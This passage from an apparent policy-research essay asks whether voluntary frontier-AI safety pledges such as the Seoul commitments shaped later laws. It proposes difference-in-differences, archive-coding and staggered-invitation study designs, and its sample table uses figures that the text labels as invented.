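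It is hard to say how much the Seoul commitments influenced the laws. Legislators could have copied Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework directly, since both were public months before the summit. A developer that did not sign the commitments has also adopted the idea. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. The laws also contain several features that the Seoul text lacks, including fines and fixed deadlines for reporting incidents.

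The pledges may even have delayed regulation or made it milder. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to" regulation. Governments that can point to a voluntary promise are under less pressure to pass a law. If they later write the promise into law, its limits carry over. California's law, for example, still lets each company define its own thresholds. To measure the indirect effect, researchers would have to guess what legislators would have written without the summit, which is much harder than guessing what one company would have done.

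Drafting records could narrow the range. The most informative evidence would be a feature that first appeared in the Seoul text, was absent from every earlier company framework, and was later included in a statute. Interviews with the statute's drafters could then establish where they found it.

### A better study

Researchers could combine the three tests by measuring how much more signatories changed on named practices than on unnamed ones, then subtracting the same difference for non-signatories. The figures in this example are invented, and each is a change in the percentage of practices that companies documented.

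| | Practices in the pledge | Similar practices left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | +30 points | +15 points | 15 |
| Non-signatories | +10 points | +8 points | 2 |
| Estimated effect | | | 13 |

The 15-point rise among signatories on practices left out of the pledge reflects everything that made those companies more open in general. The 2-point gap among non-signatories reflects whatever made the named practices more popular everywhere, such as public worry about cyberattacks. Only the remaining 13 points could be due to the pledge, and attributing them to it assumes that no other cause affected only the named practices at signatories.

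Most of the material needed to study the effect of pledges separately from other pressures already exists in web archives. A team could collect the dated policies, system cards and blog posts of about thirty developers from 2022 onwards, and fix a list of about twenty practices before reading the documents. Coders who did not know which companies had signed, or when, would mark each practice as present or absent in each quarter. Ending the study period in July 2025 would exclude the direct effects of the EU's duties and the state laws, but not any changes developers made in anticipation of them. Companies joined the White House and Seoul commitments at different times, which would help the team distinguish a pledge's effect from a general trend.

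Researchers could collect the missing baseline for the US accord of September 2026 before its deadlines pass. They could compare its six signatories with Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop frontier models but did not sign. This would mean asking all eight companies now whether they had an outside auditor and a board committee on 28 September, the day before the signing, and asking again in February, after the deadlines. Eight companies are too few for a statistical test, but dated board minutes or contracts would show whether a signatory appointed its auditor before or after making the promise.

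A government planning a new pledge for a larger group, such as companies that build products on other developers' models, could invite them in two randomly chosen waves, six months apart. Until it was invited, the second wave would be a proper comparison group, because the order of invitations would not depend on companies' enthusiasm for the pledge. Such a trial would need many companies. With 25 in each wave, and 40% of the second wave publishing test results before being invited, researchers could reliably detect an effect only if nearly 80% of the first wave published theirs.
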